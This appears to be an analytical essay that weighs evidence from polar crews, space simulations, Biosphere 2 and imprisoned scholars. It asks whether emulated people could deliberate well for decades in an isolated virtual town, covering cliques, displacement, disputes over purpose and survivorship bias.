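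Crew C began the winter as the most closely knit of the three. One person organised most of its dinners and parties, which brought scientists together with the carpenters, plumbers and mechanics. Around midwinter this person withdrew from social life because of harassment, mainly by one colleague, and nobody took over. By October the scientists were spending their free time in the library and the tradespeople in the bar. Crew A had three such organisers, so its parties could have continued if one had withdrawn.

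Palinkas reports in *On the Ice* that the divided crew had three cliques of five people each and six people who belonged to none. The united crew had a core of 16, five people loosely attached to it and six who were independent. The divided crew was more tense, depressed and angry than the united one.

Morale differed significantly between the crews ($p < 0.0001$), but this doesn't show that informal roles caused the difference. Ranking the three crews by their supply of informal roles gives the same order as ranking them by morale, but two rankings of three crews would match by chance one time in six. Low morale could also have weakened the roles, since a crew that is falling apart will probably stop agreeing about who its leader is. The story of the harassed organiser is more persuasive than the statistics because the order of events is known, but it is only one case.

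Crew C's early closeness also suggests that designers couldn't safely pick a group by how well its members got along in a trial of a few weeks.

### A winter with sensors

In a newer study at Concordia, *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) gave 12 crew members wearable sensors that recorded who was close to whom, so the study didn't rely entirely on what people said about one another. The crew wore them for two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and then answered questionnaires.

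Loneliness and conflict rose over the winter, and cohesion fell. The French and Italian members increasingly kept to their own nationality, most of all in month 9. Some people also became more suspicious. The average score for feeling watched or talked about by others rose from 18.5 to 22.4 between months 3 and 6, on a scale from 16 to 80. Cantisani and colleagues report $p = 0.03$, but that matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. A model using all four rounds also found an increase, so the rise is probably real, though less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

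People reported more conflict and suspicion in the periods when they spent more time close to others. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that close confinement, rather than isolation alone, may strain a crew. If so, the designers of a virtual town could reduce that strain by providing as much space as people want. But the sensors couldn't distinguish an argument from a friendly chat, and the conflict may have led to the contact, because people who are quarrelling may have more to sort out. The paper's results show daily contact falling between the first and last rounds, while its discussion describes it as rising. The sensors registered no contact on about 40 percent of the days recorded for each person, and the station doctor thought that crew members sometimes took their sensors off on purpose when they wanted to be left alone.

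Cantisani and colleagues rightly describe their study as a sample of one group. The split by nationality could be peculiar to that winter, although other researchers have also seen winter crews form subgroups of similar people.

### Exclusion and blame

Nobody has a good estimate of how often crews have serious conflicts. According to Health24's *Polar madness is real* (2012), a press report on a 2008 Lancet review by Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld, 40 to 60 percent of people on polar expeditions may suffer negative effects. These include depression, poor sleep and anger as well as conflict with colleagues, so the figure is only an upper limit for conflict. Historical accounts don't help much either. According to a passage from the review quoted in Mind Hacks' *A bipolar expedition* (2012), those from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries rarely mentioned quarrels or mental illness because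 explorers were supposed to be strong and resilient.

The clearest published case of exclusion is in Sandal's *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation* (2001), a study of three people who spent 135 days in a mock-up of the Mir space station in Moscow. They competed for leadership at the start. Around the middle they became less cohesive and more aggressive towards mission control. In the final weeks they quarrelled openly, and two of them eventually shut out the third, who had no other company.

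A man left another Moscow simulation, SFINCSS-99, after the New Year party mentioned earlier. Press reports at the time described a fight between two of the men and a woman's complaint that another volunteer had kissed her against her will. Supolkina and colleagues record only that the crew "reported problems in interaction" and that one person left. Such wording is a reason to read crew research cautiously, because "interpersonal tension" can cover both mutual dislike and something one person did to another.

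Scapegoating is harder to document than exclusion. At McMurdo, the largest American station, some members of the search-and-rescue team went on a weekend trip up a volcano without telling anyone, and bad weather delayed their return. Palinkas writes that the community "effectively ostracized" them. But they had broken a safety rule and could have forced less qualified colleagues to risk their lives looking for them, so the blame was at least partly deserved. In Sandal's crew, the published summary gives no reason for the third person's exclusion. These cases show that small crews exclude members, but not that they invent or exaggerate those members' faults, which scapegoating requires.

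### Displacement onto mission control

Nick Kanas, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, explains displacement with the example of a man who can't shout at his boss, so he goes home and kicks the cat. *Psychosocial issues in space* (Kanas, Salnitskiy and colleagues, 2001) tested the idea on nine missions connected with Mir. Five American astronauts, eight Russian cosmonauts and 58 members of mission control filled in weekly questionnaires about their mood and the atmosphere in their group. The team reported strong evidence that crews displaced tension onto mission control, and that mission control displaced it onto management.

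A second study on the International Space Station had a similar result. The British Psychological Society's *New horizons* says that when tension rose among the study's 17 astronauts, their ratings of support from the ground tended to drop. In *The Psychologist*, Kanas adds that Wang and Wu replicated the finding during a simulation in Beijing. The Mars-500 crew also reported about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another.

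Displacement could explain a link between tension in the crew and low ratings of the ground, but so could other things. A failed pump could make a crew irritable and also lead mission control to send more orders. Mission control may also have been less supportive in bad weeks because its own staff were under strain. Spaceflight Now reports that the ground staff in the Mir study were more tense, tired and confused than the people in orbit. The ground staff also seem to have displaced tension in the same way, even though they went home every evening, so displacement may be a feature of any stressful job rather than an effect of isolation.

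When a crew complains to mission control, it is hard to tell whether the crew is displacing tension from elsewhere or objecting to something mission control did. For *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* (Supolkina, Shved and colleagues, 2023), a Russian team that included Vadim Gushin coded about 165,000 recorded statements to the ground by 15 cosmonauts. On days with a heavy workload, the cosmonauts made 2.3 times as many statements overall, but 3.5 times as many complaints and 4.5 times as many confrontational remarks. The team thought this could be a sign of displacement. But mission control helps to set the workload, and the same article criticises its "overbearing and over-controlling" style, so mission control may have caused many of the complaints.

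A stricter test would compare the crew's ratings of mission control with what mission control actually did. Researchers who didn't know how tense the crew had been could read the transcripts and score how helpful mission control was each week. If the crew's ratings fell in tense weeks while the researchers' scores stayed level, displacement would be the best explanation.

Published null results on displacement are hard to find, but this is limited evidence for displacement because few teams have looked for it, and the Beijing study used methods similar to Kanas's. The idea that crews avoid conflict among themselves by venting at outsiders has weaker support. The crew Sandal studied was aggressive towards mission control and still fell out later. Johnson and colleagues argue that an outside threat unites a group only briefly and tends to make its existing conflicts worse once the threat passes.

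Emulated people running at high speed might lose even the outlet of blaming outsiders, because they would hardly ever hear from them and so would have little to be annoyed about. They might resent the designers who put them there, or have nobody to blame except one another.

### Closing ranks

Crews also tell outsiders less as time goes on. *The dynamics of communicative interaction of the crew with outside parties*, a 1997 Russian study, calls this "closing" and "internal censorship". Its isolated crew talked to the ground about fewer subjects and preferred some duty teams to others. They also became sensitive to people's tone and expected their concerns to come first. They increasingly used the radio to unload their feelings, so a crew can complain more even while it tells outsiders less.

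Mars-500 included a simulated loss of all communication. Supolkina and colleagues report that when crew members couldn't quickly check what mission control thought, they began to mistrust mission control. Both sides then acted on guesses about each other, and both grew more dissatisfied. The SIRIUS-19 crew's messages to mission control dwindled, and the crew had become more cohesive by the end. Supolkina and colleagues mention that detachment might encourage groupthink, in which a close group values agreement over checking whether it is right, but they didn't measure groupthink.

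At the South Pole, a united crew was happier than a divided one, but happiness isn't the goal of a deliberation, and a united group may be quicker to dismiss criticism from outside. *Living on the edge*, which draws on interviews with people who had lived in isolation, warns that detachment can grow into shared resistance to advice. Most of the interviewees realised only afterwards that they had lost their sense of proportion.

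### How quarrels could distort conclusions

Tension, scapegoating and subgroups in small crews are fairly well described, but no psychologist has studied a crew while it settled questions of value, so we can only infer whether they would affect a deliberation's conclusions.

Someone who falls out with a colleague at home can talk to people who have no stake in the quarrel, but a winter crew has no neutral party and no newcomer who hasn't heard the gossip. In a deliberation, this would probably discourage dissent, because a person who expects to live with the same 20 people for the next fifty years has a strong reason to keep an unpopular objection to themselves.

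A winter crew also can't get away from a quarrel. Palinkas reports that people at McMurdo and the South Pole spent as much as 60 percent of their leisure time alone in their rooms. In a later study at the South Pole, colleagues sought and gave less advice as the winter went on. Avoiding one another is a sensible way for mechanics and astronomers to keep the peace, because most of their work can continue. Deliberators who did the same would stop raising the subjects they disagreed about, and could mistake the silence for consensus.

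Small irritations also matter in a small crew, which is why Antarctic stations have rules against leaving dirty dishes or wearing outdoor boots in the lounge. Someone who hums at every meal will do it about 900 times in a ten-month winter and about 110,000 times in a century. Nobody knows whether the others would get used to the humming after the first few thousand meals or come to hate it, in which case they might also stop listening fairly to the hummer's arguments.

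Similarly, if a group blames one member for its problems, the views that person defends may lose support for reasons unrelated to their merits. The group may also stop looking for other causes, such as a bad voting rule.

When friends copy one another's votes, a group can lose most of the benefit of its size without anyone becoming less intelligent or less honest. Suppose 21 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 83 percent of the time. Now divide them like the South Pole crew, into three cliques of five, with the other six people on their own. If everyone in a clique copies the same member, the majority is right only 66 percent of the time, which is little better than asking one person. Real friends don't copy one another so completely, and some questions of value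 may have no right answer.

Cliques could also help a crew deliberate, because three groups that rarely talk may keep three different views, whereas a single core might settle on one too early. The South Pole researchers measured morale and mood, so we can't infer from their results which kind of crew would think better. Winter crews can also be more tolerant than stories of ostracism suggest. Palinkas found that, in a 1989 crew at McMurdo, people with poor emotional stability and performance were not socially isolated.

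Selecting people for their ability to cope might produce a group that endures a long deliberation well but contributes little to its discussions. In the study of 657 winterers mentioned earlier, the men whose symptoms decreased over the winter tended to have little need to include others or be included by them.

### Group size and diversity

The crews in these studies range from three people in Sandal's simulation to 12 at Concordia and 27 in the united crew at the South Pole. McMurdo has about 200 people in winter, but researchers haven't mapped its whole community month by month, as they did with the South Pole crews. The virtual town of at least thirty people proposed under Armstrong's post would therefore be slightly larger than the largest crew mapped this way.

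Nobody has varied the size of a crew while keeping everything else the same, but some effects follow from arithmetic. A group of $n$ people contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 3 pairs for three people and 435 for thirty. If each pair had a 1 percent chance of a lasting feud, a crew of three would probably avoid one altogether, while a town of thirty could expect about four. But each person in the town would have 29 possible companions and would fall out, on average, with fewer than one of them. A larger group is therefore more likely to contain a feud and less likely to leave anyone completely alone. It also has enough people to form factions, which three people can do only by leaving someone out.

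The effects of diversity depend on how the differences are distributed. Each American on Mir lived with two higher-ranking Russians. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reports that the Americans were on average less happy than the Russians, and that Kanas suggested their minority status as one explanation. Their lower rank is another possible explanation. The Concordia crew had two national groups, each large enough to be self-sufficient, and split along national lines. The South Pole crews split by occupation instead.

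Johnson and colleagues recommend choosing people with similar backgrounds and different informal roles. This may be good advice for a polar station, but a group deciding on humanity's values needs people who disagree about them. It might be better to choose members so that their differences don't all divide the group in the same way. If all the religious members spoke one language and all the secular members another, every argument about religion would also be an argument between two groups of friends. Mixing languages and occupations within each moral camp would give people reasons to spend time with their opponents. No study of an isolated crew has tested this.

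## Biosphere 2 and disagreement about a group's purpose

The eight people who lived in Biosphere 2 from 1991 to 1993 split into two groups of four, partly over what the project was for. The South Pole crews mostly split by occupation, so the Biosphere 2 crew is a closer comparison for people deliberating about values. However, its members were also hungry, short of oxygen and caught up in a fight among their employers.

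### Two years under glass

Biosphere 2 is a sealed greenhouse complex near Tucson, Arizona, covering about three acres. John Allen, who led a commune on a New Mexico ranch, conceived it, and the Texas billionaire Ed Bass put up about $150 million. It contained a farm, living quarters and small versions of a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh and an ocean. On 26 September 1991, four men and four women went in for two years, planning to live on the food, air and water produced inside.

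Within two weeks of the mission's start, crew member Jane Poynter cut off a fingertip in a threshing machine and left for surgery. She returned the same day with a duffel bag of supplies. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the company running the project did not disclose the bag until January. It held plastic bags, two reference books, film and computer parts, but the secrecy encouraged people who suspected a hoax.

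In her memoir *The Human Experiment* (2006), which KK excerpts in *Big Systems*, Poynter writes that the crew ate an average of 1,780 calories a day while doing hours of hard farm work. They lost about 16 percent of their body weight on average. In the Los Angeles Times' *Food Shortage Fed Tension in Biosphere 2*, the botanist Linda Leigh recalls that some of them served uneven portions to see whether the first people in line would take the biggest.

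Oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air to about 14.5 percent in 16 months. Microbes in the rich soil used it up, and the building's concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide that plants could have turned back into oxygen. By then, breathing inside was like breathing at an altitude of about 4,100 metres. The managers pumped in oxygen in January 1993. Mark Nelson, another of the eight, writes in *Pushing Our Limits* (2018) that within minutes the crew felt decades younger, and that he heard running feet for the first time in months.

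By then the crew had long since split. The Arizona Daily Star, which interviewed Poynter, dates the split to about six months in, too early for the third-quarter phenomenon to explain it. Poynter, her partner Taber MacCallum, Leigh and the crew's doctor, Roy Walford, were on one side. Abigail Alling, Mark Van Thillo, Nelson and Sally Silverstone were on the other. After ten months the two groups ate at opposite ends of the table or in different rooms. Alling and Van Thillo had been Poynter's best friends when they went in. Poynter describes meeting them in a corridor one afternoon when she was with MacCallum, and all four looking away. She says they never looked one another in the face again during the remaining 14 months.

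### What the two groups disagreed about

In Gizmodo's *Want to go to space?*, Leigh says the main split was over "how we would manage the biosphere". Poynter's group wanted more research, even if it meant a less perfect seal. Alling's group backed the managers and gave priority to keeping the biosphere sealed.

The scientific advisers became part of this dispute. After a run of bad publicity, Bass had appointed a panel of outside scientists, chaired by the biologist Thomas Lovejoy of the Smithsonian Institution. In August 1992 the panel praised the vision behind Biosphere 2 but raised concerns about credibility and secrecy. The managers accepted some of its advice: they appointed a director of research and let samples and equipment pass through the airlocks, so the crew did more research and less manual work.

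The panel still broke up the following February. Deseret News' *Biosphere advisory panel disbands in frustration* reports that six of its 11 members voted to dissolve it. Lovejoy blamed a lack of progress, while Bass blamed personality conflicts with the managers. Eugene Odum, another member, called it "a failure of human relationships" rather than of science. People evidently disagreed about what the advisers were for, too. A later explanation was that the panel had exceeded its mandate by calling for management changes, but according to Vanity Fair's *Biosphere and Loathing*, Bass had asked the scientists to review the managers' competence as well as the research.

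Outside help was even more divisive. In November 1992 the crew ran short of produce and began eating seed stocks that they hadn't grown inside. Poynter told the company's publicity director about this. The chief executive, Margaret Augustine, then dismissed Poynter and ordered her to come out, but Poynter stayed. She believed, correctly, that the company could not remove her without in effect ending the experiment. Alling's group considered importing food a failure by definition, and feared that Poynter's group would do it to keep up their strength for research.

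The words "by definition" make this a dispute over purpose. If everyone had agreed that the aim was a sealed system, they could still have argued about whether they needed a delivery of food, and harvest figures would have helped to settle that. But no harvest figure could settle whether a sealed system mattered more than the research. Personal friction differs from both because it depends on particular people. Replacing someone who hums at meals ends the humming, but replacing Poynter with another person who put research first would not have ended the argument. In practice, disputes over purpose and personal friction are hard to keep apart, and *Living on the edge* notes that people who can't get away from their crew find it harder to separate professional discussions from personal tensions.

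Nobody had settled the aim of Biosphere 2 in advance. Poynter calls it a scientific project, a work of art, a business, a teaching tool and a prototype for space bases, and says that twenty people working on it would have given nearly twenty different answers. Nelson (2018), in an article for his old college's magazine, lists only three main goals, including education and the development of ecological technology. His book describes the first mission both as a trial run to find flaws and as a chance to gather as much data as possible, so either group could have quoted it in support of its own view.

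People still judge the project by different aims, even when they don't seem to disagree about the oxygen. In February 1993, Time's *Biosphere or Biostunt* said that the project was starting to look like "a $150 million stunt". The historian Lisa Rand says it wasn't a failure and was ahead of its time, as quoted in QOSHE's *How eight people survived in a 'mini Earth'* (2025), a repost of a BBC article.

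The crew's quarrel was also part of a larger one among the company's partners, who were fighting over whether to study Biosphere 2 as a single system or let specialists study its separate ecosystems. Alling was the company's vice-president for research and Nelson was one of its directors, so the managers' dispute had participants both inside and outside Biosphere 2. *Group dynamics challenges* (Nelson, Gray and Allen, 2015) says that people in the outside power struggle enlisted the support of those inside.

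### Poynter's account and Nelson's

Poynter and Nelson agree that there were two factions and that people outside made things worse, but they differ on who was responsible. Poynter describes Allen as inspiring and funny but increasingly authoritarian, tightening his control at every piece of bad news. Evolutionary Psychiatry's *Lessons from Biosphere 2* (2010), a blog post based on her book, says that the management encouraged division and refused the crew free counselling that was already funded. Nelson writes more generally of "outside politics and power struggles". He also recalls managers reminding the crew that the airlocks were unlocked and that they could leave whenever they had had enough, while Poynter remembers being ordered to leave. Both memories may be accurate, but the two of them could have felt very differently about the unlocked airlocks.

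Poynter and Nelson also differ on how bad relations were. Poynter says that other crew members spat at her. Nelson says that one crew member complained years later of being spat at, but that there were no fistfights. He says that tensions "magically melted away" at feasts, though he calls these a temporary truce. At one dinner he had to forbid a toast "To the traitors".

In their 2015 paper, Nelson, Gray and Allen interpret the crew's behaviour using the psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion's theory of groups. Bion thought that a group could work consciously on its task or slip into unconscious patterns such as fighting, fleeing, or depending on a leader and then turning against him. The paper concludes that the crew mostly stayed on task. That may be right, but the theory makes it easy to treat opposition to a leader, in this case Allen himself, as a symptom when it might be a reasonable objection.

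Walford, who belonged to Poynter's group, provides better evidence that the crew cooperated. He said later that he didn't like some of his colleagues, "but we were a hell of a team". The crew went on growing food, recycling water and cutting savannah grass to store its carbon. Apart from Poynter's trip to the surgeon, all eight stayed for the full two years. Some of them thought they were depressed, but they showed no depression on psychological tests and scored much like astronauts. Evolutionary Psychiatry reports that a senior psychiatrist interviewed everyone near the end and found that nobody had lost touch with reality. So a lasting split doesn't require anyone to be mentally ill, and screening out vulnerable people would not necessarily have prevented this one.

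### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | Reason to suspect it | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | The crew were always hungry and watched one another's portions | Why the same four people stayed on each side |
| Low oxygen | It made people tired and disturbed their sleep | Why the split came early and outlasted the shortage |
| Earlier loyalties | Several of the crew had lived and worked in Allen's group, and Poynter and MacCallum were a couple | Why best friends ended up on opposite sides |
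| Outside pressure | Managers sought allies inside, and the press was hostile | Why shared critics didn't unite the crew |
| Disagreement over purpose | The groups held different views on research and closure | Why people who disagreed stopped looking at one another |

Low oxygen is the weakest candidate for the main cause of the rift. If the level fell steadily, it was still about 18.5 percent after six months. At the site's altitude, that is roughly equivalent to the air in Mexico City, where people still get along. The rift also lasted through the eight months after the managers pumped in more oxygen, though a quarrel can easily continue after its original cause is gone.

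The other causes are harder to rank because they depended on one another. The crew were hungry partly because of their purpose, since a truck could have delivered food on any day of the two years. If the split needed both hunger and a disagreement about closure, removing either would have prevented it. Asking what percentage each contributed makes little sense, because each would get 100 percent of the blame and the shares would add up to 200.

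We also cannot tell from one crew which causes were necessary. Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the first mission was only one of them. It is also unclear why the groups matched their members' opinions. People may have chosen friends who shared their views on research, or adopted their friends' views after falling out with the others. To tell which came first, someone would have had to ask all eight crew members privately what the project was for, both before they went in and repeatedly during the mission.

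### The second crew and the intrusion

A second crew of seven entered in March 1994 for a planned ten months. They grew all their own food and needed no extra oxygen, so they could have shown what happens without two of the five causes. But on 1 April, Bass's representatives arrived with a restraining order and police and took control of the company. Bass hired Steve Bannon, then an investment banker, to run it. Allen resigned soon afterwards, citing his "deepest concern" about the situation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Creator of Biosphere 2 Quits Project*.

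At three in the morning on 5 April, Alling and Van Thillo, who were no longer in the crew, opened several doors from outside and left them open for about 15 minutes. Five panes of glass were broken, and about a tenth of the air inside was exchanged with outside air. Alling denied sabotage. In a letter quoted by the systems analyst Donella Meadows, she said the new managers had changed the telephone and access codes, and it wasn't clear what the crew had been told. She judged it her "ethical duty" to let the crew choose whether to continue. The two later sued the company, and a court awarded them $600,000.

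During the first mission, Alling's group had opposed breaking the closure even for food. She apparently thought the crew's informed consent was a better reason to break it. Someone who knew only her position in 1992 might not have predicted this, which suggests the two groups' aims were less simple than "closure" and "research".

The Christian Science Monitor's *Arizona's Biosphere Tries to Move From Theme Park to Science Lab* reports that the second mission ended in September, when the crew left so that the new managers could evaluate the facility's scientific potential. The mission had lasted six months, about as long as the first crew took to split. Even if the second crew had got on perfectly, we couldn't tell whether good food and air were the reason or whether they left before they would have split.

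### Disputes over purpose among deliberators

The designers of a virtual environment could leave out hunger and bad air. They could also recruit people with no shared past, though the recruits would soon have one. But they couldn't leave out disputes over purpose, because the deliberators would be there to discuss purpose. Sandal and Smith note that space psychologists advise against crews with incompatible values and beliefs, but a deliberation needs people who disagree.

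Deliberators could also disagree about the purpose of the deliberation. Some might think their job was to work out what people had wanted when the run began, and others that it was to find out what people ought to want. After thirty years, one side might ask for new members or outside critics to correct value drift. The other might regard any outside influence as contamination, much as Alling's group regarded imported food. Each side could consider the other's plan a failure by definition, even if they agreed on every fact about the group's condition.

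The Biosphere 2 crew's continued cooperation is weaker evidence than it seems that emulated people would keep cooperating. In The Scientist's *Lessons from Biosphere 2*, Nelson says the crew knew that anything harmful to Biosphere 2 was also harmful to them. Emulated people in a comfortable virtual town wouldn't face that danger, so they would lack this reason to cooperate. Also, people who aren't speaking to each other can still cut grass or do most of the work at a polar station, but they can't deliberate together.

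The people outside might also change their minds about the purpose. Four days passed between the takeover in 1994 and the intrusion. For deliberators running 1,000 times faster, that would be about 11 years, and they might spend those years working for people who no longer ran the project.

Biosphere 2 doesn't show that such disputes usually end in a lasting split. Churches and universities argue about their purpose for centuries, though their members aren't confined together. The founders of Biosphere 2 might have avoided some of the trouble by deciding beforehand who could authorise a food delivery and on what grounds. Deliberators could start with such rules, but they would also need a way to change them, or the designers' first idea of the group's purpose would bind them for a hundred years.

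## Serious intellectual work done in prison or seclusion

People who expect a long deliberation to go well can point to the theorems and books that prisoners have produced. Jean Leray laid the foundations of a new area of topology in a prisoner-of-war camp, and Antonio Gramsci wrote some of the twentieth century's most influential political theory in Fascist prisons.

Such cases could support two claims. The weaker is that isolation doesn't prevent first-rate thought, and one good example proves it, at least for the kind of isolation in that example. The stronger is that isolation helps. The mathematician André Weil wrote from his cell that "nothing is more favourable than prison for the abstract sciences". The lecture notes *Poncelet Leray Weil* are about the chance captivity gives people to devote themselves fully to mathematics, and Marta Cerruti of McGill University asks whether there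 is "something special about prison and mathematics". To establish the stronger claim, someone would have to show that these people did better work in captivity than they would have at home.

The designers of a deliberation would have to know that people who think in isolation usually reason about as well as they would outside. The weaker claim doesn't establish this, though isolation wouldn't need to improve their reasoning.

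### Leray and the camp universities

Leray was a professor at Nancy and an artillery lieutenant. He lived in Oflag XVII-A, a German camp for captured officers at Edelbach in Austria, from July 1940 to May 1945. *Leray in Edelbach* (Sigmund, Michor and Sigmund, 2005) describes rooms that held 100 men each, two showers a month, hunger and bitter cold. *Recherche et enseignement en captivité. Leray à Edelbach* (Sanchez-Palencia, 2015) says Leray wondered whether he would survive. He took heart from Jean-Victor Poncelet, a French officer who had worked out the basis of projective geometry without any books as a prisoner in Russia from 1812 to 1814.

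Before the war, Leray had mostly studied the equations of fluid flow. He said later that he had hidden this expertise from the Germans, in case they put him to war work, and had turned to topology because it seemed unlikely to have military uses. He wrote a three-part work on topology, which a French journal published in 1945. His ideas grew into sheaf theory, a systematic way of combining information about small pieces of a space to describe the whole. Sigmund and colleagues say the theory originated in the camp, whereas *Constructing projective modules* (2024) dates it to about 1946, so Leray probably only began the theory in the camp.

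Leray was also rector of a "University in Captivity". Out of about 5,000 inmates, almost 500 earned degrees, which the French authorities later confirmed. Lectures in Barrack 19 ran from eight in the morning to eight in the evening and covered subjects from probability to Arabic and horse breeding. The camp held three other university-level mathematicians, according to *Examining Mehrtens' (Counter)modernism in captivity* (Friedman, 2024). The Academy of Sciences in Paris helped stock the camp's library. The mathematicians reviewed papers for a German journal, which gave them access to research that no longer circulated in occupied France.

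Universities of this kind existed in many officers' camps because the Geneva Convention exempted officers from labour. One camp library had 35,000 books. The historian Stuart Elden's *Books written by French professors while prisoners of war* (Progressive Geographies, 2025) lists several other books from Leray's camp. The biologist Étienne Wolff wrote two, and the geologist François Ellenberger, who had almost nothing to study there, observed his own mind and wrote about memory. The philosopher Raymond Ruyer drafted a book on psychology and biology and thanked the camp's "biological circle" for its conversations. These men had intellectual company, so the camp is better evidence about a large group with a decent library than about one person thinking in a cell.

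### Five other prisoners

The mathematician André Weil spent the early months of 1940 in a military prison, mostly in Rouen, because he had failed to report for duty. He had a cell to himself and visits from his family, and said that he knew captivity "from its most benign side only". In April he sent a short note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which is related to the famous problem about prime numbers. A court gave him five years, but suspended the sentence when he joined a combat unit.

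The philosopher Bertrand Russell spent about four and a half months in Brixton Prison in London in 1918 for an anti-war article that the government considered a threat to relations with the United States. Friends arranged privileged treatment for him, so he could furnish his cell, read his own books and see visitors every week. He wrote *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* and began *The Analysis of Mind*. He later recalled that prison was quite agreeable in many ways because nobody could interrupt his work, a benefit that scholars can also get without being confined.

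Gramsci's imprisonment was much harsher. The police arrested him in November 1926, while he was leading the Italian Communist Party, and a Fascist court sentenced him to more than 20 years. He began his notebooks in 1929 and had filled about 30 by 1935, when he became too ill to continue. His friend Piero Sraffa, an economist, paid for books, and his sister-in-law Tatiana Schucht wrote to him and visited. But the prison censored his letters and limited how many books he could keep in his cell. He also fell out with some of the other communist prisoners over party policy. He died in April 1937, within days of the end of his reduced sentence.

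The historian Fernand Braudel spent 1940 to 1945 in German camps, first in Mainz and then in Lübeck, and wrote the first version of his history of the Mediterranean in the age of Philip II there. In Mainz he could borrow from the city library, one of the best in Germany. In *Geschichte als Schlüssel zur Welt*, a review of Braudel's camp lectures, Leutzsch stresses that Braudel was not cut off from scholarly contacts or literature. Braudel exchanged letters about his work with Lucien Febvre, a senior historian in France.

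The most recent case is Azat Miftakhov, a Russian mathematician and anarchist serving a sentence for "justifying terrorism". HuffPost Greece's *Ρώσος μαθηματικός λύνει πρόβλημα μέσα από τη φυλακή και δημοσιεύει τη λύση* reports that he worked for about four months on a modified version of Chui's conjecture, without a library or the internet. Bernard Randé, a French mathematician in a group campaigning for Miftakhov, sent him the problem and helped prepare the paper. A French journal published the solution in summer 2026. The result is original research, but nobody has claimed that it is as important as Leray's.

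| Prisoner | Books | Letters | Colleagues | Release date | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leray | Camp library and recent research | Yes, censored | Three other university mathematicians | Unknown | Hungry and cold, but able to work |
| Weil | Yes | Yes | By letter, and family visits | Unknown until his trial | Good |
| Russell | His own | Yes, including smuggled ones | Weekly visitors | Within six months | Good |
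| Gramsci | A limited number | Few, and censored | Few, and some were hostile | Far off, later brought forward | Failing |
| Braudel | City and camp libraries | Yes | Other scholars in the camps | Unknown | Good enough to teach and write |
| Miftakhov | No library | Very limited | One, at a distance | Fixed by his sentence | Unclear; he has reported torture |

All six had help from at least one person outside. Poncelet and Miftakhov came closest to working from memory, and even Miftakhov had someone who suggested a problem. The cases therefore support the weaker claim only for isolated people who still get help from outside.

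Christopher Havens, who is serving a long sentence for murder in the United States, learned mathematics in solitary confinement. According to Scientific American's *Pioneering Advanced Math from Behind Bars*, a prison employee slipped packets of algebra problems under his door, and he had reached calculus by the time he left solitary months later. So the conditions that harm many prisoners didn't stop him from learning. But he did his research after leaving solitary, and mathematicians in Turin gave him the question. He spent more than two years working by hand on the calculations for Havens, Barbero and colleagues (2020), *Linear fractional transformations and nonlinear leaping convergents of some continued fractions*.

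People tend to exaggerate these stories when they retell them. Cerruti writes that Weil came up with his most famous conjectures in prison in Rouen, but Weil published those in 1949. From prison he announced an earlier result that helped lead to them. Sigmund and colleagues write that Poncelet was a captive in Russia for five years, but he was there for less than two.

### The prisoners who wrote nothing

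Suppose someone compiles a list of 20 famous works written in prison. If the writers came from a pool of 20,000 educated prisoners, one prisoner in 1,000 wrote something famous. If they came from a pool of 200, one in ten did. The list would look the same in both cases, although the odds differ by a factor of 100.

Even the right odds would show little about prison's effect without a comparison to similar people outside. If one in 1,000 of those people also wrote something famous, the larger pool would suggest that prison made no difference, while the smaller pool would suggest that it helped a great deal. If the rate outside were one in 100, the larger pool would suggest that prison had prevented nine out of ten famous works.

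Lists of people who did intellectual work in prison rarely mention prisoners who got little or nothing done. *Prison Mathematics Project*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on a charity that Havens co-founded, names Évariste Galois, Russell and Weil among mathematicians who were imprisoned, but doesn't name any who proved nothing there. Progressive Geographies does mention some unproductive scholars. Walter Henning, an expert on ancient Iranian languages, was unable to work while the British held him on the Isle of Man. The linguist Émile Benveniste seems to have written nothing during 17 months in a German work camp.

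Benveniste, Leray and Braudel were all outstanding scholars, so ability doesn't explain the difference in what they produced in captivity. Benveniste was in a work camp, whereas Leray and Braudel were officers and had their days to themselves. A list of great prison books therefore depends partly on which prisoners were left alone to write.

The French officers' camps come closest to having a known number of prisoners who could have done important intellectual work. They held around 29,000 officers, but nobody seems to have counted how many were capable of such work or how many produced any. The count is better for mathematicians. Friedman puts their number at about ten and names 11. One of the 11, Leray, produced a theory of major and lasting importance. That is 9 percent, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to 41 percent.

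We also don't know what the 11 would have done at home. Leray had won a major prize in 1940 for earlier work, so he might well have produced something just as important in Nancy, perhaps about fluids. Captivity clearly changed his subject from fluid dynamics to topology, so topology may have gained at the expense of fluid dynamics. Friedman plausibly suggests that restricted access to books and colleagues could push a mathematician towards new techniques or questions, but he doesn't claim that it makes the results better on average.

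Captivity didn't stop the 11 trained mathematicians in the count from working, and all of them took part in the camp universities. Bernard d'Orgeval, who had studied geometry in Rome, finished a doctoral thesis in a camp in 1943 while also preparing much of a second one in law. He complained in the preface that he couldn't consult all the literature he needed. His former teacher Federigo Enriques, whom Italy's racial laws had driven from his post, was among the people who sent him books.

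The Prison Mathematics Project gives a partial count of the prisoners who attempt such work today. When Scientific American wrote about the charity, it had paired 171 prisoners in 27 American states with mentors. The article describes Havens's published work and one other participant who was preparing a paper. But these 171 had sought out mathematics, many had little formal training, and some had only recently started, so we can infer little from them about what experienced thinkers would do.

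### Work that others can check

Weil knew that his prison proof was unfinished. *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (2015) quotes his later explanation that publication would normally have seemed premature, but in April 1940 nobody could be sure of tomorrow. The proof relied on what he called an "important lemma", which required theory that nobody had yet developed. In 1941 he announced a more elementary proof that avoided the problem, and he later developed the missing theory. In the meantime, other mathematicians could read his published note and object to it, and *La guerre des recensions* (2011) is devoted to the quarrel over its reviews.

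Leray's work had a different weakness. He warned in a 1942 note that in his situation he could not guarantee his results were original. Readers with a full library could check that for him. After the war Henri Cartan, another leading French mathematician, reworked sheaf theory into a form more people could use.

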